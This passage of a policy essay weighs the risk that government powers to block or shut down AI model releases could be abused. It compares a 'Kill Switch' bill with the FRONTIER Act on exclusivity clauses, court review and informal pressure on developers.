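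The Center for American Progress gives more specific examples of how an administration could abuse control over releases. An administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. A president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. He could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. The think tank has no evidence that any of this has happened, and its examples concern the present informal system, not a statutory one.

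The main reply comes from Rasser, who argues that officials already have the power critics fear, and use it with fewer limits. His example is the June shutdown, which began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. In his view, a law with deadlines, written findings and court review would be harder to misuse.

The reply is convincing only if the new power replaces the old ones. The Kill Switch bill leaves existing powers untouched, so an administration that wanted to punish a developer could use either an export letter or the new power. The new power would also let it stop an American company from serving American customers, which IEEPA and export controls do not clearly allow. The FRONTIER Act does much better because it has an exclusivity clause, though it leaves a gap for officials who cite a different danger.

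Court review might not stop abuse either. Challenges under the Kill Switch bill and appeals under the FRONTIER Act would go to the appeals court in Washington, which upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in September. Judges who defer to the government on national security may also accept a weak justification for a shutdown, particularly under the FRONTIER Act's lenient standard of review.

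Officials may also get a developer to restrict a model without issuing an order, as they did when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, which might include such a request. But a developer would have to be willing to sue its regulator to enforce the clause. Congress could make informal pressure easier to detect by requiring officials to report every request to delay or limit a release.

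With that duty, review by a judge within days, and a tighter exclusivity clause, the FRONTIER Act would probably leave less room for abuse than the current system does, while the Kill Switch bill, as introduced, would probably leave more.
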